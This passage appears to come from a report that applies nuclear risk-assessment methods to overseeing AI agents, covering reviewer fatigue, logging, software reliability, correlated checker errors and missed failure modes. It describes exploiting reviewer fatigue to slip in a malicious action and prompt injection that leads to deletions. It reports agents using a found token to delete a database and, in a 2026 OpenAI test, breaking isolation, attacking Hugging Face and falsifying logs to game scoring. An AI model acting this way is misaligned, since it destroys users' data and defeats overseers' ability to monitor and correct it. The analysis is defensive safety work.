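In the simulation, reviewing every action is worse than reviewing about two-thirds of them, but this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. An attacker could exploit that fatigue by hiding one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. When the simulated system sends 88% of routine actions to a reviewer who can handle 25, this attack succeeds 40% of the time. When the system sends 26%, the reviewer is still fresh and always stops the attack. Real reviewers are less reliable than this from the start, so cutting the number of requests would probably help less than the simulation suggests.

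### When logging reduces harm

Logging reduces harm only if somebody notices the problem and reverses it before the harm is final. The share of harm it removes is roughly w × c × r, where w is the chance that somebody reads the entry in time, c is the chance that the reader spots the problem, and r is the chance that the reversal works.

Suppose a deleted database can be restored for 48 hours, as Railway now allows. Suppose also that the person reading the log catches 60% of wrong deletions, and that restoring works 90% of the time. If they read the log every day, they see every entry in time, and logging removes 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the harm. If they read it once a week, only two-sevenths of deletions are still reversible, and logging removes 15% of the harm.

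In the worked example, people can reverse a bad code edit before it is merged. Logging a message to an outside party helps only if the recipient is slow to act, for instance if the hosting company takes a week to close an account.

Volume also limits how much risk human review can remove. The agents make 50,000 code edits a year, or 137 a day, and about 500 of them are wrong. A person who reads a random 1% would see about five of the wrong ones. That helps estimate how often the agents make mistakes but prevents very few of them. Reducing the risk much requires software that searches every log entry or tests every edit before the merge.

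Auto mode relies on this kind of later review for edits to project files. In the test by Ji and colleagues, the agent made 51 unsafe changes through such edits. Some of the files controlled jobs or stored data, so an edit could cause harm before anyone reviewed it.

Another option is to make more actions reversible. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares approval systems inside a harness that rolls back a command if the approver blocks it. Rollback can undo changes to files inside the harness, but it cannot recall a message the agent has already sent.

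### Dividing limited review time

Review time should go where each extra minute removes the most risk. The next table compares three ways to use that time in the worked example. The times and the 60% catch rate for a careful review are invented.

| Use of the time | Minutes per year | Catch rate | Total modelled risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds on each of 100 migrations | 50 | 13.6% | 12% |
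| 10 minutes on each of 100 migrations | 1,000 | 60% | 52% |
| 30 seconds on each of 2,000 outside messages | 1,000 | 13.6% | 1.2% |

Going from a quick look at migrations to a careful one takes 950 more minutes and removes another 40% of the total risk. Spending about the same time on a quick look at every message removes about 1%. The company should therefore review migrations carefully before it starts reviewing messages. Even if the careful review's catch rate were as low as 20%, it would remove about five times as much extra risk as looking at the messages.

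According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to people for review. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval prompts show whether an action can be undone, which would help reviewers decide where to slow down. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that reviewers not benefit from the work they approve, and that several people share long or high-stakes tasks so that each can rest.

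A classifier can check every action because it costs little to run and, in Anthropic's experiment, its catch rate did not fall as sessions got longer. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but its testers caught only 5% of the commands the classifier missed, so a person reading the same text will probably add little. A careful reviewer with ten minutes should spend them on information the classifier didn't have, such as which database the command will reach, how many rows it changed in a trial run on a copy, and when somebody last restored the backup successfully.

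## Why software failure probabilities are hard to estimate

The worked example relies on two assumptions, that one database migration in a hundred goes wrong and that one in a hundred of those permanently destroys customer data. Nuclear engineers get such figures for pumps and valves by counting failures at many plants. Engineers have disagreed since at least the 1980s about whether anyone can do the same for software, and most of their arguments also apply to agents.

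### What the probability describes

Two identical pumps running side by side wear out and fail at different times, but software doesn't wear out. Its faults are design mistakes present in every copy from the start, and a conventional program given the same input in the same internal state always produces the same result. NASA's Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, accept that software reliability is in this sense "meaningless", because a program either meets its specification or doesn't. Errors still occur unpredictably, though, because the inputs arrive unpredictably.

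A software failure probability depends on the mix of inputs as much as on the program. Suppose a booking program crashes for anyone born on 29 February. About one person in 1,461 has that birthday, so the program fails for about 0.07% of customers. If a maternity ward used the same program to register babies born on 29 February, it would fail for every newborn.

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so an agent can respond differently to the same request. Its overall error rate also depends on the mix of tasks it gets. Suppose an agent picks the wrong database half the time when two databases have similar names, and never otherwise. If 2% of its tasks involve similar names, its error rate is 1%. If the company buys a competitor and the share of such tasks rises to 20%, the error rate becomes 10%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

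Some safety engineers reject probabilities for design faults altogether. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that these critics consider such probabilities a waste of resources and an invitation to self-delusion, and would rather demand better development practices. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between two sets of practices requires asking which would lead to fewer accidents, which is a question about probability. They add that careful development makes it more likely that a program has no faults, but doesn't show that a faulty program fails less than, say, once in 10,000 uses.

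Safety standards also differ on this. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes one that gives no guidance on certain methods for predicting software reliability, because nobody could place confidence in their results. Another, IEC 61508, highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical category of software. A failure probability stated without context can mislead, as critics say, but a company can avoid much of the problem by stating which tasks, tools and settings the figure covers.

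### How much testing can show

Suppose a company checks n actions that represent normal use and finds no failures. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would have made a clean run less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

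p ≈ 3 / n

To support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. The aviation target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours would require 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years. A target this strict can still make sense. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one catastrophic failure in 30 years.

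In the worked example, file reading, code edits and outside messages did not need approval because each action had less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a permanent loss of data. By the same arithmetic, proving this from a record with no such losses would take 3 million actions of each kind. At the assumed volumes, that is 6 years of file reading, 60 years of code edits and 1,500 years of outside messages.

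A risk model needs less data because it splits the problem into parts that can be tested separately. If 3,000 checked actions contain no errors, the chance of an error is probably below 0.001. If 3,000 deliberate errors on a copy of the system cause no loss, the chance that an error causes a loss is probably below 0.001 too. Multiplying these limits gives a limit of one in a million on the chance that an action causes a loss, after 6,000 trials instead of the 3 million needed to test it directly. But this works only if the deliberate errors resemble the agent's real ones. If the agent tends to make mistakes that also defeat the backups, the true risk could be much higher.

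Engineers have tried to shorten testing by extrapolating from the bugs they have already fixed. Butler and Finelli applied this method to a program whose failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after one fix to 0.0008 after six. If the trend continued, the program would reach their target after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug alone would take about another 340,000 years. The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.

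Littlewood and Strigini explain that debugging slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving the rare ones. In one command-and-control system, testers had to run the software for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure to fix the first 40 failures. By the 130th, the multiple had grown to 70. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

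They also calculated that, for someone with no prior opinion, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. Anyone who wants a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test essentially has to believe before the test that the program is that reliable.

### Why separately written programs share mistakes

Engineers can build a very reliable system from less reliable parts if the parts fail independently. N-version programming applies this idea to software. Several teams write the same program separately, and the computer takes a majority vote on each output. Butler and Finelli give the example of three programs that each fail once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion runs.

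Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random acceptance tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

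Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas the reported statistics imply that independent failures would have produced only about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programmers at different universities made the same mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer also misunderstood the geometry and checked for only one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, that three points on a straight line can form.

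Difficult inputs can produce this result even if the programmers have nothing in common. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random half of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each program fails on 0.5% of inputs, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.0025%. Instead, both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.25% of all inputs, which is 100 times as often.

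Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. They had concluded only that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of their programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger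 than the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one program caused more than half of all the failures, and a vote easily removes an outlier like that. Voting did little about the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 models. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain there would have been if the programs had failed independently. When the programs all came from one model, the share was below 30%.

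### What shared mistakes do to a checker

PRA analysts handle shared failures with common-cause models. The simplest is the beta-factor model, in which β is the share of a part's failures whose cause disables its backups too. If each of two pumps fails with probability Q, then:

Probability that both fail ≈ βQ + (1 − β)²Q²

In the earlier example, one pump failure in twenty affected both pumps, so β was 0.05. Analysts estimate β from pooled records of equipment failures. More detailed models separately estimate how often a shared cause disables two, three or more components in a group.

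The same idea applies when a second model checks an agent's actions. Let β be the fraction of the agent's errors that come from a misunderstanding the checker shares, and let m be the fraction of the other errors that the checker misses. The checker then catches a fraction (1 − β)(1 − m) of the agent's errors.

| Errors the checker shares (β) | Caught if it misses 10% of the rest | Caught if it misses 1% of the rest |
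|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 63% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 40% |

When β is high, making the checker more careful hardly helps. A company gains more by choosing a checker that makes different mistakes.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Models used as graders tended to overrate models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same one.

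Newer studies also found that language models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

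Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for pairs of models with more independent errors. They measured how similar the writing of 38 models was by how well a compression program could shorten two texts together, which reveals shared patterns. Agreement on wrong answers, on a scale where 0 is chance, was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing very different models therefore roughly halved this agreement but didn't eliminate it.

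None of these figures measures β for tool calls. Kim and colleagues' 60% describes questions that both models got wrong, whereas a company needs to know how often the checker fails when the agent does. Studies of models that review work come closer to measuring this, but their results conflict. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only about 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge were wrong in the same places.

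Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model plus one by another company's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the other company's strongest model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song warns that the records for the same-model reviews are incomplete.

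A company can measure the problem directly by giving the checker the agent's past errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends this because overall accuracy can be misleading. If 10 of 1,000 actions are wrong and the checker approves everything, it is right 99% of the time but catches none of the errors. The paper also argues that a checker helps most when it reads evidence the agent did not use. If both rely on the same outdated list of databases, the checker will probably make the same mistake as the agent, even if it is a different model.

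### How nuclear regulators cope

Nuclear plants increasingly use digital controls, so the NRC has had to regulate them without reliable failure rates for software. Since 1993, its policy has been to treat a shared software failure as possible and examine the consequences. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs a backup that is unlikely to fail for the same reason and can perform either that function or a substitute for it. The control room must also have manual controls that do not depend on the suspect software.

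In 1997, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the issue for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its members acknowledged that software failure probabilities were controversial but agreed that a PRA could use them to judge how much digital systems mattered to the whole plant. They thought leaving software out of the model would be worse. The committee also advised the NRC not to rely on different programming teams, languages or suppliers to prevent shared failures. It preferred functional diversity, such as one system that shuts the reactor down on high temperature and another that does so on high pressure.

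Brookhaven National Laboratory later studied how to estimate software failure probabilities for the NRC. Experts at its 2009 workshop agreed that PRAs could treat software failures probabilistically. Its researchers then tried two methods on a control system at a test reactor in Idaho. One used a statistical network to estimate the number of remaining faults from the quality of the development work. The other tested the software on inputs drawn from accidents in the reactor's PRA, to match the conditions in which the system would have to act. The 3/n limit applies to the second method, as it does to any other test.

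In 2022, the NRC's staff proposed a more flexible policy in SECY-22-0076. The Commission approved an amended version in 2023, and the staff updated its review guidance in 2024. An applicant can now use risk calculations to argue that a shared software failure needs less protection or a different kind. For example, it can assume that the failure is certain and calculate how much core damage frequency would rise. If the rise is small, nobody has to know the software's true failure rate. The common-cause RAW test in 10 CFR 50.69 uses the same principle.

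A company could do this for its agents by setting e to 1. In the worked example, if every file read in a year were wrong, the company would expect 500,000 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.005 losses, or one in 200 years, so it could perhaps let agents read files freely without knowing their error rate. If all 100 migrations were wrong, it would expect one loss a year, so migrations need a safeguard that works even when the agent and its checker are both mistaken. A delay before deletion or a backup in a separate account would qualify, but a second model reading the same request would not. The company still has to get h from tests of its backups and other safeguards.

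### The case for system-theoretic analysis

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the N-version study, argues that looking for failed parts is the wrong approach to software, because many accidents happen when every part does what its designers specified but the parts interact in a way that nobody controlled. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, the sensors registered a jolt as the legs unfolded, and the software treated the jolt as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors and the software both worked as designed, so a failure rate for either would not have revealed the danger.

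Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), uses no probabilities. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back to each controller. For every control action, they consider four ways it could be unsafe. The table applies these to an agent that migrates a database.

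| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| A necessary action is missing | The agent doesn't make a backup first |
| The action is itself unsafe | The agent migrates the live database when staff meant the test copy |
| The timing or order is wrong | The agent deletes the old table before copying its contents |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent stops halfway and leaves orders split between two tables |

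Finally, analysts ask how each case could happen and write requirements to prevent it. For example, the agent might choose the live database because nothing in its input identifies the database as live. Analysts could then require the harness to look up and show the database's status before every migration.

PRA practitioners have made two main replies. One is that STPA produces a long list without showing which items matter most, and an owner with limited money needs to know which to address first. The other is that PRA can accommodate Leveson's point. Garrett and Apostolakis argued in 1999 that analysts should look for the contexts in which software does the wrong thing and estimate how likely those contexts are. EPRI and Idaho National Laboratory have since developed methods that use STPA to find dangerous software behaviour and fault trees to work out its effect on the plant.

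Combining the two seems sensible for agents. STPA is better at finding dangers such as the half-finished migration, which a model built from e and h would count as one more "wrong" action. But a company still has to decide which actions a person should see first, and STPA does not rank them. Sorting its results by the size of the possible loss would give a rough order without any failure rates.

### What is different about agents

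The most serious extra difficulty is that models change. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a small fix to a program can introduce a new fault of any severity, and that only a long run without failures can show that it hasn't. A new model may behave differently on every task. If the provider replaces the model every three months, a company that runs 100 migrations a year sees only 25 with each version. Even if all 25 go well, the company can conclude only that the error rate is below about 12%.

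A good record with earlier models is weaker evidence that the next one will be safe than it seems. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a development method has succeeded n times out of n and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After five safe models, the sixth would still have a 1/7 chance, or about 14%, of being unsafe.

An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, memory and tools, so changing any of these can make old data less relevant. Agents built on similar models may also be vulnerable to the same inputs, which *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls "monoculture collapse". The paper recommends testing in stages that gradually increase the harm a failure could do.

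Attackers make the probabilities even less useful, because they choose the inputs. If one web page in a million happens to contain words that trick an agent into deleting data, the natural failure rate is one in a million. But an attacker who discovers those words can put them on every page the agent is likely to read. For actions an outsider could trigger, the company should assume that the agent will sometimes do the worst thing its permissions allow, and rely on safeguards that keep h low.

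Agents produce far more data than reactor software, which is a large advantage in estimating failure rates. A shutdown system may go years without a real emergency, while a large provider's agents can take millions of actions a day. Ten million representative actions without a failure would support a rate below 3 in 10 million. Many agent error rates are also high enough to measure easily. To show that fewer than 1% of code edits are wrong, a company needs a sample of only about 300 edits with no errors.

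However, this limit assumes that reviewers notice every failure. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, which left the reliability of the test equipment and of the pass-or-fail judgements as a larger source of doubt. If reviewers notice only a share d of wrong actions, the limit rises from 3 / n to 3 / (n × d). With the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, 30,000 apparently clean actions would support a failure rate below about 1 in 1,400 instead of 1 in 10,000. Actions from the same session are also not independent trials, because an agent that misunderstands its task may make 50 related mistakes in a row. A million actions from 1,000 sessions can therefore contain much less information than a million independent trials.

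When a model update makes old data obsolete, companies can replace some of it by saving past tasks, with their files and databases, and rerunning them on the new model. If the new model completes 3,000 varied tasks without an error, its error rate on that kind of work is probably below 1 in 1,000. This result does not cover hazards absent from the saved tasks.

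## Failures that the risk model leaves out

A company could measure every failure rate in its risk model correctly and still lose its data to a failure that nobody put in the model. Nuclear engineers call doubt about such gaps completeness uncertainty. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the NRC, defines it as uncertainty from contributors to risk that the PRA does not account for.

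Completeness uncertainty concerns what a risk model leaves out. It differs from parameter uncertainty, which concerns the numbers in a model, and from model uncertainty, where experts disagree about how to represent something. A company has parameter uncertainty if it can't tell whether a wrong migration destroys data one time in 100 or one time in 20. Its model is incomplete if it has never considered that one request might delete a database and its backups together, and the model's uncertainty ranges won't reflect that omission.

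### Known and unknown gaps

Analysts know about many of the gaps in their models. A plant's owner may have no earthquake model, or may have judged fires started by earthquakes negligible and left them out. Engineers have no agreed method for modelling some problems, such as ageing equipment or bad management.

The owner can deal with a known gap by extending the model, or by showing with a simpler calculation that the missing item can't affect the decision. The most cautious calculation is a bounding analysis, which shows that the risk is negligible even in the worst credible outcome. An outcome is credible if relevant experts believe it could happen and have a sound technical basis for that belief, so a bounding analysis helps protect the plant only against outcomes that experts already find believable.

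Drouin and colleagues rely on other methods, such as safety margins, to deal with unknown gaps. They also want owners to monitor the plant and correct problems as they appear. Under their procedure for reviewing completeness, NRC staff check the model's scope, its level of detail and the owner's reasons for leaving things out, so they can examine only gaps that somebody has noticed.

The depth of the NRC's review also depends on how close the calculated risk is to the limit. Staff generally don't audit the PRA if the risk is about a tenth of the limit or less, but they probably do if it is near the limit. This is a sensible use of their time when the calculation is roughly right. But leaving out a major danger lowers the calculated risk, so a model with a serious gap may get a lighter review.

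### How an omission becomes a low grade

If a component is missing from the model, no cut set contains it. Its Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) is effectively 0, and its risk achievement worth (RAW) is 1 because assuming it has failed doesn't change the calculated risk. Both values are below the nuclear cut-offs. Plant owners limit this problem by keeping strict requirements for any item that nobody has rated, but that doesn't help when the item is in the model and one of the ways it can cause harm is not.

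File reading in the worked example could have this problem. In the model, each read has a 1 in 100 billion chance of causing permanent data loss. But the agent in the PocketOS incident found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a database. Suppose the company's analysts overlooked that route, and one file read in 50 million actually leads to a loss this way.

| | Without the token route | With the token route |
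|---|---|---|
| Expected losses per year from file reading | 0.000005 | 0.010005 |
| FV of file reading | 0.0004 | 0.46 |
| FV of database migrations | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Years per expected loss, all actions | 87 | 46 |
| Oversight of file reading under the decision rule | None | Logging |

File reading goes from the least important class to tied for most important. The company would have had to think of the token to discover this, because a sensitivity study that multiplied 0.000005 by five would still have produced a tiny number and would not have revealed the change.

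### What the 1975 study left out

The NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first big test of whether analysts could list the accidents that mattered. In 1977 the NRC asked a group of seven under Harold Lewis to review it. Their report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), called the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more. The reviewers could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that it understated the uncertainty. The study had put its estimate within a factor of 5. The reviewers thought that range was too narrow but could not offer a better one.

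The group said that nobody can construct a mathematically complete set of event trees and fault trees, but that analysts can show with reasonable assurance that they have omitted only small contributions to risk. The group did not think the study had shown this for fires, earthquakes or accidents that people start, all of which the study had treated as negligible.

Lewis and colleagues also noticed a problem: the study discarded event trees that seemed too unlikely to matter before looking for shared causes of failure. Suppose an accident needs three failures, each with a probability of 1 in 100. An analyst who assumes the failures are independent would calculate a probability of one in a million and might discard the accident. If a single fire can cause all three failures and happens once in 1,000 cases, the accident is about 1,000 times as likely as the analyst thought, but it is no longer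 in the model when the search for shared causes begins.

The members disagreed about how much this mattered. In the three years since the study, nobody had found a new accident sequence that doubled or tripled the estimated risk, and some members concluded that unknown sequences would raise the estimate by a small factor at most. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Frank von Hippel doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience.

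The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. The industry was less worried, and EPRI's *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* maintained that the study was probably quite pessimistic and that, if it was optimistic, it was off by a factor of less than 4.

### Three accidents and the models of their day

In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that engineers had designed to be independent. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves, and their only source of extra water was a pump meant for another purpose. They repaired the valves in time. Builders had broken the rules on keeping cables apart, so the plant also differed from the drawings that an analyst would have used.

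The Reactor Safety Study did not identify fire as an important cause of accidents, although an appendix analysed the Browns Ferry fire after it happened and estimated a 1 in 300 chance that it would have melted the core. Lewis and colleagues harshly criticised the arithmetic. The appendix treated the time at which the last four valves failed as random and calculated a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner, but they failed because their shared air supply ran out. The group wrote that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a tank of petrol has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

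At Three Mile Island, in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The 1975 study had already found that small leaks, minor disturbances and human error contributed a lot to the risk, and six months before the accident Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect this. But analysts at the time mostly modelled operators failing to do something necessary, and seldom modelled them turning down a safety system that was working. AI agents' mistakes, too, are often wrong actions rather than omissions.

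In March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima nuclear plant, and a tsunami then flooded the emergency generators. Three reactors melted down. Analysts had long modelled the loss of all power at a plant, but risk studies of Japanese plants concentrated on failures that begin inside the plant, and PRAs usually covered one reactor at a time. These studies therefore provided little information about the risk of a tsunami disabling several reactors at once.

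Before these accidents, engineers knew about fires, stuck valves and tsunamis, but had judged them negligible, modelled them in the wrong form or put them outside the scope. This is somewhat encouraging, because a company can look for known omissions. It also means that listing known omissions does little good if nobody acts on the list.

### Predicted and observed core damage

If PRAs regularly left out important failures, core damage should happen more often than they predict. The 1975 study's central estimate was one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. American plants had run for several hundred reactor-years when Three Mile Island happened. If we take that as roughly 500, the central estimate implied a 2.5% chance of a melt by then, and the top of the study's uncertainty range implied about 12%. One accident is weak evidence against the estimate, but it favours the reviewers who thought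 the range was too narrow.

The later record depends on what one counts. Cochran's figure after Fukushima used 11 events worldwide, but other counts are just as defensible.

| What is counted | Events | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran's list | 11 | 14,400 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Each melted reactor at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 5 | 14,400 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
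| Each of those three accidents once | 3 | 14,400 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| American light-water power reactors only, to 2026 | 1 | About 5,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

It makes sense to count Fukushima once when estimating how often accidents begin, because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, and three times when estimating the risk from each reactor.

Every rate in the table is higher than 8 × 10⁻⁵, the top of the range that analysts estimated for American boiling-water reactors. Omissions could explain the gap. So could the improvements that owners made after each accident, because the record includes plants as they were before. Chance could also explain much of it. With one accident in 5,000 reactor-years, the true American rate could be anywhere from about 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, a range that includes nearly all of the predictions. The record therefore can't settle whether today's PRAs are complete, but it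 makes it unlikely that the early ones overstated the danger by much.

*Review of PRA in Regulated Power Reactor Applications* (Kee and Johnson, 2016) quotes a defence of PRA by Doorn and Hansson that accepts this limit. They argue that PRA can make people concentrate on dangers whose probabilities they can estimate and neglect the rest, so people can't rely on it alone to judge safety, especially where attackers are involved. They also consider it indispensable for setting priorities among identified dangers. On this view, a company should use a risk model to rank known dangers and other methods to protect itself from the rest.

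### A test case from July 2026

AI agents have also failed in unexpected ways. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran the agents in closed test environments and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how OpenAI's software would score their work. The counts are approximate because the investigators, two from the AI evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days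 at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI had anticipated part of this incident. According to its technical report, its controls were meant to prevent unauthorised network connections, so its engineers had thought of an agent getting out. They seem not to have anticipated large-scale cooperation between agents. Even after agents had been exchanging messages for weeks, the significance of this was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting incidents. Similarly, analysts had modelled a loss of power at Fukushima but not the event that caused it.

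Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. A risk model in which each agent works only on its own task would omit this behaviour, even with careful estimates of e and h.

Grading single actions would probably have missed the early stages. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files through a service they were allowed to use for installing software. If a harness had assigned each post the same risk as a file read in the worked example, all the posts together would have added 7 × 10⁻⁷ to the running total, far below the 10⁻⁵ at which the decision rule pauses an agent. A cumulative limit can't compensate for an overlooked danger, because it adds up the same mistaken estimates.

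The later stages would have been easier to catch, because using a stranger's credentials or running code on another company's servers ought to need approval under almost any scheme. OpenAI says the guardrails in its products would have detected the activity as unsafe, but they were not running in the test environment. The omission was therefore partly one of scope, much like that of a PRA that covers a reactor at full power but leaves out shutdown.

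The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own logs, because they wrongly expected the scoring software to check them. Wijk and colleagues found successful alterations, all small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The earlier estimate of what logging achieves assumed that the log is accurate. A few random false entries would hardly change that estimate, but an agent hiding something will falsify the entries that would reveal it. The harness should therefore write the log somewhere the agent can't reach.

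The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has reported agents escaping closed environments to cheat on tasks. Because such failures are already known, a company that builds a risk model today should include them.

### Warnings before the accident

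When an accident requires several independent failures, some of them usually happen first without the rest. In the example of three failures, each with a probability of 1 in 100, the first two should occur together about 100 times for every accident. Engineers call these partial accidents precursors. Lewis and colleagues wanted analysts to study precursors with the same methods they use for accidents.

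They also wrote, in September 1978, that nobody had yet recognized a precursor of an accident missing from the 1975 study, except possibly Browns Ferry. But one had happened a year earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, when a relief valve stuck open on a reactor of the same make as Three Mile Island's. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and the crew worked out the problem in time, but the lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

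The NRC began a precursor programme in 1979. Its analysts take an actual event, mark whatever failed as "failed" in the plant's risk model, and calculate the probability that the event would have led to core damage. An event is a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. If the estimate of 1 in 300 for Browns Ferry is right, that event was significant.

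OpenAI had plenty of precursors. These come from its own report.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for each other in a shared service, then reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of the activity |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the service | An alert led staff to the message board; they advised that the test need not stop |
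| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found and removed a shared password |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board | Had restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Detected suspicious activity on 19 July |

A precursor analysis on 27 June would have counted both the isolation between agents and the control of the shared service as failed. The main remaining barrier was the network controls, which other agents had already got past in May. This would have been a clear reason to stop, even without a probability estimate. Also in May, agents had used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, though OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July attack.

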